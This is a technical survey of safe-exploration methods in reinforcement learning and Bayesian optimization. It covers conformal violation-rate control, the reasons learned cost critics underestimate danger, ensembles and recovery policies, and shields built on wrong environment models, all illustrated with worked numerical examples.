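The GP's lengthscale was therefore three times too long, as in the cosine example. Zhang and colleagues ran each algorithm 1,000 times, with 50 noise-free trials per run. SafeOpt aims for no violations, but its average violation rate was above 0.3 for much of the run. SAFE-BOCP stayed within its target of 0.3 throughout.

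SAFE-BOCP also found better solutions. Its optimality ratio, the value of its chosen solution divided by the best possible value, levelled off at 97.5% by trial 20. SafeOpt levelled off at 94.5% by trial 25, when its violation rate was still above 0.3. But the target violation rate of 0.3 is loose, since it permits 15 unsafe trials. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the target, SAFE-BOCP's solutions got worse because it spent more time at the seed.

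A second test used 20 trials, a target of 0.1, and a range of norm bounds for SafeOpt. With the right lengthscale and a high enough bound, SafeOpt made no unsafe trials and reached an optimality ratio of about 83%, compared with 84.5% for SAFE-BOCP. With the wrong, longer lengthscale, SafeOpt exceeded its target even when its bound was at least the norm calculated with the right lengthscale. On a continuous range of inputs, the function's norm is infinite under the longer lengthscale, so no finite bound would have been valid. SAFE-BOCP stayed below 0.1 in every case, and its optimality ratio was slightly higher with the wrong lengthscale, at about 87.5%.

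Adding noise made SafeOpt safer. With the wrong lengthscale and a norm bound ten times the norm under the right lengthscale, SafeOpt met its safety requirement only once the noise variance reached about 0.1. SafeOpt's β grows with the noise, so it certifies fewer points as safe when readings are noisier. A more accurate sensor can therefore make SafeOpt less safe when the model is wrong. SAFE-BOCP met its requirement at every noise level, although both methods generally found worse solutions as the noise increased.

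Two more realistic tests gave similar results. In one, the algorithms recommended 100 films to each of ten users, and a film counted as unsafe if its rating was below 4 out of 5. SafeOpt, with a guessed norm bound of 3, recommended some unsafe films, while SAFE-BOCP kept the share of unsafe films below each target. In the other, the algorithms chose the temperature and acidity for a simulated chemical reactor. SAFE-BOCP met its target at every noise level, while SafeOpt met it only when the noise was high.

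### Where an average is good enough

SafeOpt's guarantee covers every trial, provided its model is correct. SAFE-BOCP doesn't require a correct model, but it limits only the average rate of unsafe trials over the run, not when they occur or how bad they are.

The agent must also survive each unsafe trial and recognize it as unsafe. If the first trial destroys the machine, the run ends with a violation rate of 100%, whatever the target was. If damage shows up only weeks later, the agent counts the trial as safe and becomes less cautious. A target for the average violation rate is therefore suitable for film recommendations, small chemical batches or a robot that falls onto a mat, but not when a single failure could kill someone or wreck the only machine.

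The machines in a fleet can still all fail at once if each runs its own copy of SAFE-BOCP. If they instead take turns and share one running excess, the first failure returns every machine to the seed.

Even where some failures are tolerable, SAFE-BOCP responds to a near miss and a disaster in the same way. In *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) call this "severity-blindness" and warn that several severe violations can push a system out of control faster than the method adapts. In their version, a prediction error that leads to a violation counts as $1 + wc$ instead of 1, where $c$ is the severity from 0 to 1 and $w$ is a weight the designer chooses. With a weight of 5, an accident of severity 0.8 counts as five errors. This lets them bound the average harm as well as how often violations occur, but the method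 still responds only after an accident.

### When the agent can't observe safety directly

In some problems, the agent can't tell whether a trial was unsafe even after running it. A clinical trial may require a new drug to do nearly as well as the standard treatment, but nobody can observe how a patient given the new drug would have done on the standard treatment. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) estimates an upper limit for that missing outcome using conformal prediction on earlier patients. It counts a trial as unsafe if the new drug's outcome falls too far below the limit, and uses the result in SAFE-BOCP's update.

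The limit can be too low, so Avery and colleagues use a stricter target to allow for missed violations. The earlier patients must also resemble the new ones, or the designer must reweight the earlier data to correct for the difference. The target violation rate in Avery and colleagues' motivating example is 1%, and by the formula for $\alpha'$, such a trial would need more than 100 patients.

### Conformal methods for reinforcement learning

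In reinforcement learning, the agent needs a warning before it fails, so the error signal often comes from a learned prediction. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses a learned function that scores how safe the future looks after each action. If the score for the task policy's next action is below a threshold, a fallback policy takes over. After each step, the method, ACoFi, compares the score with a revised one based on the new observation, and raises the threshold if the first score was too high.

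In a simulated driving task of 1,000 steps, a fixed threshold led to 140 unsafe steps on average. ACoFi reduced this to 36 with a target error rate of 0.2 and to 20 with a target of 0.1. The car reached 1.16 goals per run with the fixed threshold, 1.20 with ACoFi at the 0.2 target, and 0.80 at the 0.1 target. However, Huriot and colleagues counted a step as unsafe when the learned function scored it as unsafe. Their guarantee also limits errors in the learned scores, not accidents.

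ACoFi can fail to detect that its learned function is wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested it on a simulated car that went 1.5 times as fast as in training when it entered a slippery patch. ACoFi's error signal stayed at zero for several steps, and the car hit an obstacle. The signal compares two scores, but both came from a function trained on the wrong model, so the comparison didn't reveal the error.

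Cao and Bansal instead measure the error by comparing the state the model predicted with the state inferred from the robot's latest observations. They use the worst safety score among all states within that error of the next prediction. On the slippery patch, this made the car steer away in time. On a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato into a bin, their method rescued twice as many failing runs as the best alternative when the arm worked from delayed images.

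Cao and Bansal say their method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee. It guarantees only a weak limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the allowed error. With the settings for their simulated arm, and if new runs resemble the calibration runs, that limit is 30% of steps plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer, and it holds with 95% probability.

Other methods try to limit the risk before any accident happens. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) puts conformal intervals around a learned model's predictions, then checks, at a chosen confidence level, whether the system will stay safe for a fixed number of steps. The result becomes part of the agent's training objective.

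*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with data from a policy already known to be safe. The method limits how much more likely the new policy can be than the safe one to take any given action. To set this limit, it reweights the safe policy's data to estimate the risk of each candidate policy. It begins with the safest candidates and moves towards bolder ones only while the estimated risk, plus a margin, stays within the designer's tolerance. Simply choosing the boldest candidate that looks safe would favour those whose risk the data happen to underestimate.

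The resulting guarantee applies from the first deployment, so the agent doesn't need to have accidents before it becomes cautious. But it limits only expected harm, so individual failures can still occur, and it assumes that the environment doesn't change. The agent also can't try an action that the safe policy never takes, because any multiple of a zero probability is still zero. The method therefore allows exploration only if the safe policy already varies its actions.

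## Learned cost critics that underestimate danger

A cost critic can overestimate or underestimate danger, but several parts of its training push its estimates down, and an agent that searches for low estimates makes the problem worse.

### How a critic learns from its own predictions

Each training step moves the critic's estimate $Q(s,a)$ for action $a$ in state $s$ towards the target

$$y = c + \gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

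by reducing the squared difference between the two. Here $c$ is the cost just incurred, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the policy would take there. This is the Bellman update. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight. The target contains the critic's own estimate for the next step, which is called bootstrapping. It lets the critic learn from single steps, but it also lets an error at one state spread to the states that lead there.

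If the cost is 1 for a failure that ends the run and 0 otherwise, the critic estimates the chance of failure. The target becomes $c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,Q(s',a')$, because no further cost can follow a failure.

With a discount factor below 1, even a perfect critic gives distant danger a low score. A failure that is certain to happen in $k$ steps scores $\gamma^k$, which is 0.11 for a failure ten steps away when $\gamma = 0.8$. A limit of 0.10 on the critic's output therefore doesn't limit the chance of failure to 10%.

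### What the agent does with the estimate

Besides filtering out actions whose estimate exceeds a limit, an agent can use a recovery rule, which hands control to a separate policy when the estimate gets too high, or a penalty during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as often the most practical way to train a constrained policy. The policy maximizes

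$$J_R - \lambda\,(J_C - d)$$

where $J_R$ is the expected reward, $J_C$ is the expected cost and $d$ is the cost budget. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the cost is over budget and can fall again once it is under.

An underestimate makes a filter accept dangerous actions and makes a recovery rule act too late. It can harm the penalty method in two ways. Suppose the budget is 25, the true expected cost is 30 and the critic's estimate is 22. The policy is penalized too little for dangerous actions, and $\lambda$ falls when it should rise, because the estimate is under the budget while the true cost is over it. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that reward estimates can be far off and still be useful if they rank the actions correctly, whereas a cost estimate has to be on the right side of a fixed limit.

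### Where the underestimates come from

Failures are rare in the data, especially if the agent is careful. An action that fails 15% of the time has a 20% chance of never failing in ten tries, and a critic trained on those ten tries alone would estimate its risk as zero. To be 95% confident that a risk is below 10%, the agent needs 29 tries without a failure. Failures can also become rare in the data again later in training. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which agents periodically returned to dangerous states after forgetting them.

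Bootstrapping adds a downward bias even if the critic's errors average zero. When the policy prefers actions with low estimated cost, the target contains the estimate for an action that looked cheap, partly because of a lucky error. For errors $\epsilon$ with mean zero,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{a'}\left(Q(s',a')+\epsilon_{a'}\right)\right] \le \min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Suppose a corridor leads to a spot with a 50% chance of failure, and each state on the way offers ten actions that all lead to the next state. The critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05, each target uses the lowest of the next state's ten estimates, and there is no discounting. The lowest of ten such errors averages −0.077, so the lowest estimate falls by another 0.077 on average with each step back along the corridor. In the sixth state back, it averages about 0.04, although the true risk is still 0.50.

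The critic can also lag behind the policy. The danger of entering a narrow passage depends on how fast the agent will drive through it, but much of the data may come from older policies that drove slowly. Many systems add to the lag by calculating the critic's targets from a slowly updated copy of it, to keep training stable. In *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), the copy takes about 140 updates to close half the gap to the current critic, and about 3,500 in the object-handling tasks.

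Experiments confirm that cost critics underestimate cost overall. Wu and colleagues studied off-policy learning, which reuses data from older policies. They compared a standard critic's estimates with the average cost over 100 test runs of the same policy, and found that the critic severely underestimated the cost and the policy complied poorly with the limit. Gao and colleagues averaged over 1,000 runs and found that two other common methods also consistently underestimated cost. One of them, CPO, is an on-policy method that learns only from its current policy's data, so using fresh data doesn't remove the bias.

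### Searching ten actions for one that passes

The way an agent uses its critic can do as much harm as the way the critic was trained. Suppose an agent has ten possible actions, each with a true risk of 0.15, and the risk limit is 0.10. The agent should reject all ten and hand control to a fallback policy. The critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05.

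An action passes if its error is at least one standard deviation below zero, so a single random proposal passes with probability $\Phi(-1)$, or 16%. If the agent searches all ten, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1-0.159)^{10} = 82\%$$

The lowest estimate averages 0.073, about half the true risk. With 100 such actions, at least one is almost certain to pass, and the lowest estimate averages 0.025.

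All ten actions are equally dangerous here, so the one the agent picks is no worse than the others. But searching for the lowest estimate weakens the filter, which blocks the agent only 18% of the time instead of 84%. Searching can still be useful when the actions differ in risk. If one of the ten has a risk of 0.05, it gets the lowest estimate 67% of the time, whereas a random choice finds it 10% of the time. The agent should therefore keep searching for low estimates but stop treating the lowest one as an unbiased measure of that action's risk.

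Searching over several actions has less effect when their errors are shared. If half the variance of each error is common to all ten actions, at least one passes 54% of the time. If the whole error is common, the probability is 16%, the same as for one random proposal. But all ten actions then pass together, so trying other actions or comparing their estimates cannot reveal the mistake. A neural network tends to give similar actions similar errors, so a real critic is probably between the extremes of independent and fully shared errors.

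The critic's errors also persist between visits, so an agent that returns to the same state will make the same choice until training changes the estimate. If the true risk of failure is 0.15 per visit, the agent has a 44% chance of getting through five visits without a failure.

One way to counter the selection effect is to lower the limit when the agent searches. With a limit of 0.044 in the example, the chance that any of the ten actions passes falls back to 16%. Another way is to choose an action with one critic and check only that action with a second. If the two critics' errors are independent, the unsafe choice passes both only 13% of the time. However, the second critic will needlessly reject some actions. If all ten had a risk of only 0.05, it would reject the chosen one 16% of the time.

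Double Q-learning (2010) similarly uses two estimates to correct the opposite bias, the overestimation of rewards. Gao and colleagues warn that this works less well when a slowly changing policy keeps the two estimates similar. The second critic therefore needs different training data, not just different starting weights.

### Training the critic to overestimate

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, put the caution into the critic's training. They start with the usual squared error and add two terms:

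$$\alpha\left(-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\right) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_D\left[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\right]$$

The states come from the recorded data $D$. The first term raises the estimates for actions that the current policy $\pi$ would take, and the second lowers them for actions in the data. The weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly the two terms affect the estimates.

For a critic stored as a simple lookup table, setting the derivative to zero gives the result of one update:

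$$Q(s,a) = y + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_D(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

Here $\pi(a|s)$ is how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi_D(a|s)$ is how often that action appears in the data for that state. The estimate rises for actions that are more frequent under the policy than in the data. The change is never negative on average over the policy's actions, so the method makes the critic cautious about the policy as a whole.

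However, the estimate falls for actions that the policy now takes less often than they appear in the recorded data. Suppose half the recorded actions in a state are left turns and half are right turns, and the policy now turns left 90% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value used in the paper, the estimate rises by 0.4 for a left turn and falls by 0.4 for a right turn. If the true risks are 0.1 for left and 0.6 for right, the estimates become 0.5 and 0.2, so the right turn looks safer even though it is more dangerous.

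This matters because the agent draws up to 100 proposals from its policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if none is within the limit. In the example, at least one of 100 proposals is almost certain to be a right turn, so the agent would turn right. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the estimates would be 0.14 for left and 0.56 for right, and the agent would correctly turn left. A neural network may behave differently from a table, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues found nearly the same performance with $\alpha$ at 0.05, 0.5 and 5. A designer should still check the critic's estimates for actions that the policy now rarely takes.

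The paper also proves an upper limit on the chance of failure after each policy update:

$$\chi + \zeta + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma} - \Delta\right)$$

In this formula, $\chi$ is the permitted chance of failure, $\zeta$ is the sampling error and $\Delta$ is the average overestimate. $\delta$ limits how far the policy may change in one update, and $\epsilon_C$ measures how much the new policy's actions could add to the risk.

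The paper's experiments used $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$. With $\epsilon_C$ at 2, the worst case that the paper considers, the first term in the brackets is 28. The overestimate $\Delta$ would have to be just as large to cancel it, but the critic's output can't exceed 1. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing at these settings unless $\epsilon_C$ is much smaller than its worst case. (Anyone implementing the method should also check the update for $\lambda$ in the appendix. As printed, it has the wrong sign and would weaken the penalty when the estimated risk is too high.)

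The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. On simulated tasks that included steering through traps, pushing a block and walking on four legs, the method cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe methods, with similar or better rewards. Failures still occurred when the permitted chance of failure was set to zero, because the critic was inaccurate early in training. The failure rate dropped below the set limits after about 500 runs.

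Stricter limits slowed learning. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also warn that if the critic overestimates danger too much, no action would pass and the agent would stop. The cap of 100 proposals prevents this, but only by letting the agent take an action the critic has rejected.

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025), a later method that learns only from recorded data, raises estimates more selectively. It requires the average estimate over unsafe and unfamiliar actions to be at least a set value, which avoids raising the estimates for familiar safe actions. But because the requirement applies to an average, a few high estimates can offset a low one, and an agent that searches for low estimates may find it.

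### Handing control to a recovery policy

An agent that rejects an action needs a safer alternative. Thananjeyan and colleagues train a task policy to maximize reward and a recovery policy to minimize the critic's estimate of the chance of failure. At each step, the task policy proposes an action, and if the critic's estimate for that action is above the limit, the recovery policy acts instead.

Before the agent starts exploring, the critic and the recovery policy learn from recorded data that include failures. In one simulated task, a robot had to lift a block without toppling others, and the recorded data contained 363 unsafe states in 20,000 steps. Performance remained good with only 1,000 steps, which would include about 18 unsafe states at the same rate, but got much worse with fewer steps. Skipping this early training did far more harm than skipping the updates during exploration.

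Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of successful runs to runs that ended in a violation. Their method's ratio was 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method's in simulation and 3 times higher on a real surgical robot. A high ratio doesn't guarantee a low violation rate, because more successes can offset more violations.

They also recorded how often the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. One version of this policy learns its actions directly, and the other plans with a learned model of the dynamics.

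| Task | Violations with recovery active, direct version | Violations with recovery active, planning version |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze, from camera images | 72% | 58% |
| Lifting a block | 95% | 98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Real robot avoiding obstacles | 0% | not run |

On the real robot, the critic missed the danger every time, even though its training data contained 649 unsafe states in 6,000 steps. In the maze and the basic lifting task, the critic usually detected the danger, but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation.

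Some of those alarms may have come too late. In the maze, the discount factor was 0.5 and the limit was 0.15. A collision that is certain to happen in two steps scores 0.25, but one that is certain to happen in three steps scores 0.125 and doesn't trigger recovery. A higher discount factor gives an earlier warning, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that raising it too far made safe and unsafe states hard to tell apart. The recovery policy would then take over so often that the task policy could make little progress.

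The recovery policy can also exploit the critic's errors because it is trained to find low estimates. The planning version compares up to 2,000 candidate plans at each step in the tasks without camera images. It adds up the critic's estimates along each plan, so some errors may cancel out. It did much better than the direct version in the lifting tasks, and Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest it compensates better for the critic's mistakes.

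A safer design uses a recovery policy already shown to be safe. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) trains its critic to predict the cost of handing control to such a policy after the next action. Because the safe policy is fixed, the critic doesn't have to track a changing policy. To make the critic cautious, the method adds a penalty at every step in proportion to the uncertainty of its learned dynamics model. If the cost so far plus the predicted cost would exceed the budget, the safe policy takes over. With a budget of 25, for example, an agent that has incurred a cost of 18 must hand over control if the predicted cost is 8, ignoring discounting.

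The paper proves that this keeps every run within the cost budget. The proof assumes that the model's uncertainty is large enough to cover its errors and that a safe policy is available from the start. If the model is too uncertain, the safe policy takes over early and the agent explores less.

### Using several critics

An ensemble trains several critics and becomes more cautious when they disagree. Wu and colleagues replace the single estimate with the ensemble's mean plus a multiple of its standard deviation:

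$$Q_{\text{upper}} = \text{mean}(Q_1,\dots,Q_E) + k\cdot\text{std}(Q_1,\dots,Q_E)$$

Suppose four critics estimate an action's risk at 0.04, 0.06, 0.10 and 0.12, and the limit is 0.10. The mean is 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.032. With $k = 0.5$ the upper estimate is 0.096 and the action passes, but with $k = 2$ it is 0.143 and the action fails. If all four critics had estimated 0.08, the action would have passed with any $k$, even if its true risk were far above the limit.

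The critics' estimates therefore need to differ where they are wrong. In this method, all the critics learn from the same data and differ only in their random starting weights, so they may all predict low risk in a region where the data contain no failures. Similarly, in a task where costs were rare, Wu and colleagues found that the upper estimate did not overestimate the true cost early in training, when the agent most needed the protection.

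A simpler rule uses the highest estimate in the ensemble. The table applies it to the ten-action example. The middle columns show how often a search finds an unsafe action that every critic accepts, depending on how much of their error the critics share. The last column shows how often a single action with a true risk of 0.05 passes if the critics' errors are independent.

| Number of critics | Search passes, independent errors | Search passes, half the variance shared | Search passes, identical errors | Safe action passes |
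|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 82% | 82% | 84% |
| 2 | 23% | 48% | 82% | 71% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 19% | 82% | 50% |

Four independent critics almost eliminate the selection effect, but they also reject half of the safe actions. If the critics share half of their error variance, an unsafe action still gets through about one time in five. Adding more critics with the same errors does not help.

Taking the highest estimate during training as well can make the critic too cautious over many steps. With independent errors of 0.05, the higher of two estimates is 0.028 too high on average, and bootstrapping accumulates this error from step to step. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the higher of two randomly drawn critics in its training targets and the highest of its ensemble of four to filter actions. The paper describes the ensemble as a heuristic,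 not a guarantee. The agent behaved more cautiously, as the designers intended, in the task with the largest prediction errors.

Wu and colleagues found that larger values of $k$ generally lowered the cost, but that overly large values held back the reward. With $k = 0$, violations increased significantly, and on two tasks the policy never settled within the limit. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), which also uses an upper estimate from an ensemble, notes that this estimate leaves fewer policies to choose from.

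To recover some of the lost reward, Wu and colleagues make the penalty react faster. In place of $\lambda$ they use

$$\max\left(0,\ \lambda + \kappa\,(Q_{\text{upper}} - d)\right)$$

where $\kappa$ sets how strongly the penalty reacts to the current estimate. With a budget of 25, $\lambda = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, an upper estimate of 27 doubles the penalty to 2 at once, and an estimate of 24 halves it to 0.5. The policy swings less, so the agent collects more data near its current behaviour. The critics then agree more closely there, and the upper estimate falls towards the true cost. With too large a $\kappa$, the policy improves much more slowly.

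The combined method, CAL, outperformed the other off-policy methods on the benchmark tasks when data were limited. Wu and colleagues also tested it on a real advertising platform, where the policy bid for adverts and had to meet each advertiser's target return. In the fourth week, CAL broke the return constraint at a rate of 17.3%, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for the alternatives, and advertisers paid more than twice as much as under the next best method. That violation rate would still be unacceptable for a hard safety limit.

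Ensembles have also done worse than a single conservative critic. In a comparison by Bharadhwaj and colleagues, a method with 20 critics eventually reached almost no failures per run, but their own method, with one conservative critic, got there much earlier. The failures before that point matter most in safe exploration.

### Adding cost near past failures

An ensemble needs disagreement to detect danger, but an agent can also remember where it has already incurred costs. Gao and colleagues store unsafe states from recent experience and add an extra cost to new states that resemble them. The training target becomes

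$$y = c + w\,c_{\text{memory}} + \gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

The extra cost $c_{\text{memory}}$ is the square root of the summed similarities to the ten nearest unsafe states in memory. Similarity falls to one half at a distance of 0.03, measured in a compressed version of the state. This distance acts like a GP's lengthscale, except that here the dangerous error is making it too short, because the extra cost will then be too low in nearby states that are also unsafe.

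The weight $w$ rises when the critic underestimates the costs the agent incurs and falls when it overestimates them. This corrects the critic using measured costs instead of its own predictions. But the published formula also multiplies $w$ by $\gamma^n$ after $n$ updates, so that the critic converges to the true cost. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this factor is below 1% after 500 updates. The protection can therefore fade before the agent reaches a new danger.

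In simulated navigation and running tasks, the method significantly reduced violations while earning rewards similar to or better than those of the alternatives. In the running tasks, the average cost stayed within the budget throughout training. A violation here means an average cost above 25 per run, so if each unsafe step costs 1, an agent can average 25 unsafe steps per run without a violation.

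The extra cost also has to be added to the right states. When Gao and colleagues replaced it with a constant, rewards fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so adding a fixed margin to every estimate is not a reliable hedge. The cost signal in their tests had no noise, and they warn that noisy costs could put the wrong states into memory. They suggest storing states with a high expected future cost instead, but that would make the memory depend on a prediction again.

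### Getting examples of failure

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports that most off-policy methods still perform poorly on safety because they underestimate cost. It lists CAL among the methods that achieve strong safety, but says the field lacks a principled way to combine cautious cost estimates with exploration that stays within a cost limit.

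Making the critic more cautious can't fully replace examples of failure. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that learns about danger only from a failure signal must fail a few times. If those failures are unacceptable, the examples must come from another source. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected examples for their navigation tasks and the real robot by deliberately steering the agent into the nearest obstacle from many starting points. For self-driving cars, where unsafe data are very expensive to collect, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing recordings and correcting for differences between the recordings and the new conditions.

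Data on past failures help only with the kinds of failure they contain. A robot arm that has learned from collisions with fixed obstacles has no examples of a person reaching into its workspace, and all the critics in an ensemble may rate that situation as safe. The designer should therefore list the hazards missing from the data and guard against them with rules that don't depend on the critic, such as a speed limit or an emergency stop.

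## Shields built on a wrong model of the environment

A shield can enforce a safety rule without relying on a learned critic, but it is only as reliable as its model of the environment. Most shields require the designer to know the model's safety-relevant probabilities in advance. Recent work tries to estimate them from data instead. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) found that shields built on plain estimates often missed their safety target when data were limited. Shields that allowed for errors in the estimates met the target but earned less reward.

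### From a safety rule to a list of permitted actions

Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield from two automata, simple machines that move from state to state as events happen. One, the rule automaton, tracks whether the safety rule is being followed. For the hot-water tank described earlier, it records how long ago the valve last moved, because the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. It enters an error state if the valve moves too soon, or if the tank overflows or runs dry.

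The model automaton is an abstraction of what the environment can do, so it leaves out everything irrelevant to the rule, such as the water's temperature. With the valve open, the level can stay the same or rise by up to 2 litres a second. With the valve closed, it can stay the same or fall by up to 1 litre a second. If the level changes in any other way, the model automaton enters its own error state.

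Running the two automata side by side gives a game between the agent and the environment, which has 602 states for the tank. The algorithm solves it backwards:

1. Mark every state that breaks the rule as lost.
2. Mark a state as lost if, whatever the agent does there, the environment has a move that leads to a lost state.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds no more states.
4. In every other state, permit only the actions that can't lead to a lost state.

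For the tank, this gives the limit of 93 litres for opening the valve.

A shield can correct the agent's choice instead of filtering the options beforehand. This kind of shield also works with a finished policy that doesn't account for it. The agent can submit a ranking of actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. Both kinds of shield use the same set of lost states, so a wrong model harms both.

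### What the proof requires

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the rule automaton can reach its error state only after the model automaton has reached its error state. So if the tank overflows while the shield is working, the model must have been wrong.

Suppose the inflow can actually reach 3 litres a second instead of 2. The agent opens the valve at 93 litres, as the shield permits, and has to leave it open for three seconds. The level could then reach 102 litres in a 100-litre tank. The correct limit would have been 90.

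After one second, before the overflow, the level is 96 litres, which proves the model wrong because it allows at most 95. From then on, the published shield permits all actions instead of becoming more cautious. Its game counts every state in which the model has failed as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model.

A designer should therefore connect an alarm to the model automaton's error state and decide in advance what the alarm will do. In the tank, closing the valve at 96 litres prevents the overflow but breaks the three-second rule, which only protects the valve from wear. The designer has to rank the rules because the shield gives them all equal priority.

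Another hedge is to widen the range of environment behaviour that the model allows. Allowing for an inflow of 3 litres a second lowers the limit to 90 litres, which restricts the agent only slightly. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the agent could no longer rule out a violation. The shield is therefore no stricter than its model requires, but each behaviour the designer adds to the model can make the shield block more actions. If the model allowed an inflow of any size, the shield could never let the agent open the valve.

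The shield also needs to identify the current state. If the level sensor can be wrong by up to 2 litres, the shield must forbid opening the valve at any reading above 91, because the true level might be above 93. In general, it can permit only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the observations. Shields for partially observed problems exist, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that these also require known dynamics.

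### A wrong probability over 20 steps

Probabilistic shields permit actions whose estimated risk is below a limit. In many environments every action carries some risk, so a shield that allowed only risk-free actions would block them all.

Suppose a shield permits actions with an estimated risk of at most 0.02 per step. It estimates a risk of 0.01 for an action whose true risk is 0.10, and the agent takes that action 20 times. The expected and true chances of at least one failure are

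$$1 - 0.99^{20} = 18\%, \qquad 1 - 0.90^{20} = 88\%$$

The agent is confidently unsafe at every step, because the estimate is only half the permitted limit.

Even with correct estimates, limiting the risk of each step doesn't limit the risk of the whole run. An action with a true risk of 0.02, taken at every step, would cause a failure in 33% of 20-step runs. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues address this by giving each run a violation budget, which is the total probability of failure that the designer will accept. The shield tracks the remaining budget. With a budget of 20%, the agent could take an action with a risk of 0.02 eleven times and would then need risk-free actions for the rest of the run.

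A budget doesn't correct a wrong estimate, though. At an estimated failure risk of 0.01 per step, all 20 steps fit within the 20% budget, and the true chance of failure is still 88%.

Too little data can easily produce such an underestimate, as it can with a cost critic. An action with a true risk of 0.10 has a 12% chance of causing no failures in 20 tries.

### Shields for a range of probabilities

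A robust shield replaces each estimated probability with an interval and assumes the worst value in it. If the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action. An optimistic shield, which assumes the best value, permits it.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues calculate the intervals using the Clopper–Pearson method, which is exact for counts of successes and failures. An action needs 183 tries without a failure before the top of its 95% confidence interval falls to 0.02. If one try in 100 fails, it needs about 800. If the designer wants 95% confidence in 1,000 such intervals at once, even an action that never fails needs 525 tries.

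The choice of interval also matters. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use Hoeffding's inequality, which puts a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

on each side of an estimate from $n$ tries, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error. They chose it for its simplicity and note that tighter intervals may be possible. For an action that never fails, this margin falls to 0.02 only after about 4,600 tries, 25 times as many as with Clopper–Pearson. A designer whose shield blocks nearly everything should check the interval method before raising the risk limit.

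Even if an outcome has never happened, no interval can prove that it is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which outcomes are possible, or that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability. The second assumption is dangerous if the designer sets the minimum too high. For example, if the minimum is 0.01 and a pump fails once in 1,000 uses, the shield may treat the failure as impossible.

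They tested their shields on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and a Pacman game, using a simulator to draw between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state. At small to moderate sample sizes, the shields built on plain estimates frequently missed the required safety level, often while earning high rewards. The robust shields met it, and as the number of samples increased, their rewards approached those of a shield built on the true probabilities. But with too few samples, as in a slippery version of Pacman, the intervals were so wide that no robust shield could meet the requirement.

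These tests were small, with three training runs per setting and 15 episodes per evaluation. A policy that breaks the rule in 5% of episodes has a 46% chance of completing 15 episodes without a violation. The theory behind the robust shields is therefore stronger evidence for them than the measured safety levels are.

Galesloot and colleagues calculate the shield from a fixed set of recorded data, without a simulator. They assume that the designer knows which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. In 1,000 repetitions on each of four benchmarks, shielding helped most when data were scarce. In Pacman, the average return of the worst 1% of shielded runs was higher than the average of all unshielded runs. These results are returns rather than violation rates, but a negative return in these benchmarks means that the policy can reach an unsafe state.

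### Learning the model during exploration

Some shields learn their model from the agent's own exploration because a real machine, unlike a simulator, can't run a dangerous action hundreds of times.

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that starts without a model of the environment. The method stores each sequence of actions and observations as a path through an automaton, then merges states that seem to behave alike. Before any merging, the shield responds to an overflow by blocking only the exact sequence that caused it. Merging lets the shield block other sequences that end in a similar state, including some the agent has never tried.

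The standard merging algorithm merges two states unless the data show that they differ. Early on, when data are scarce, this makes many safe actions look unsafe and stops exploration. Waga and colleagues instead merge two states only when a long stretch of matching behaviour supports it. They also permit any action whose result the model has no data on.

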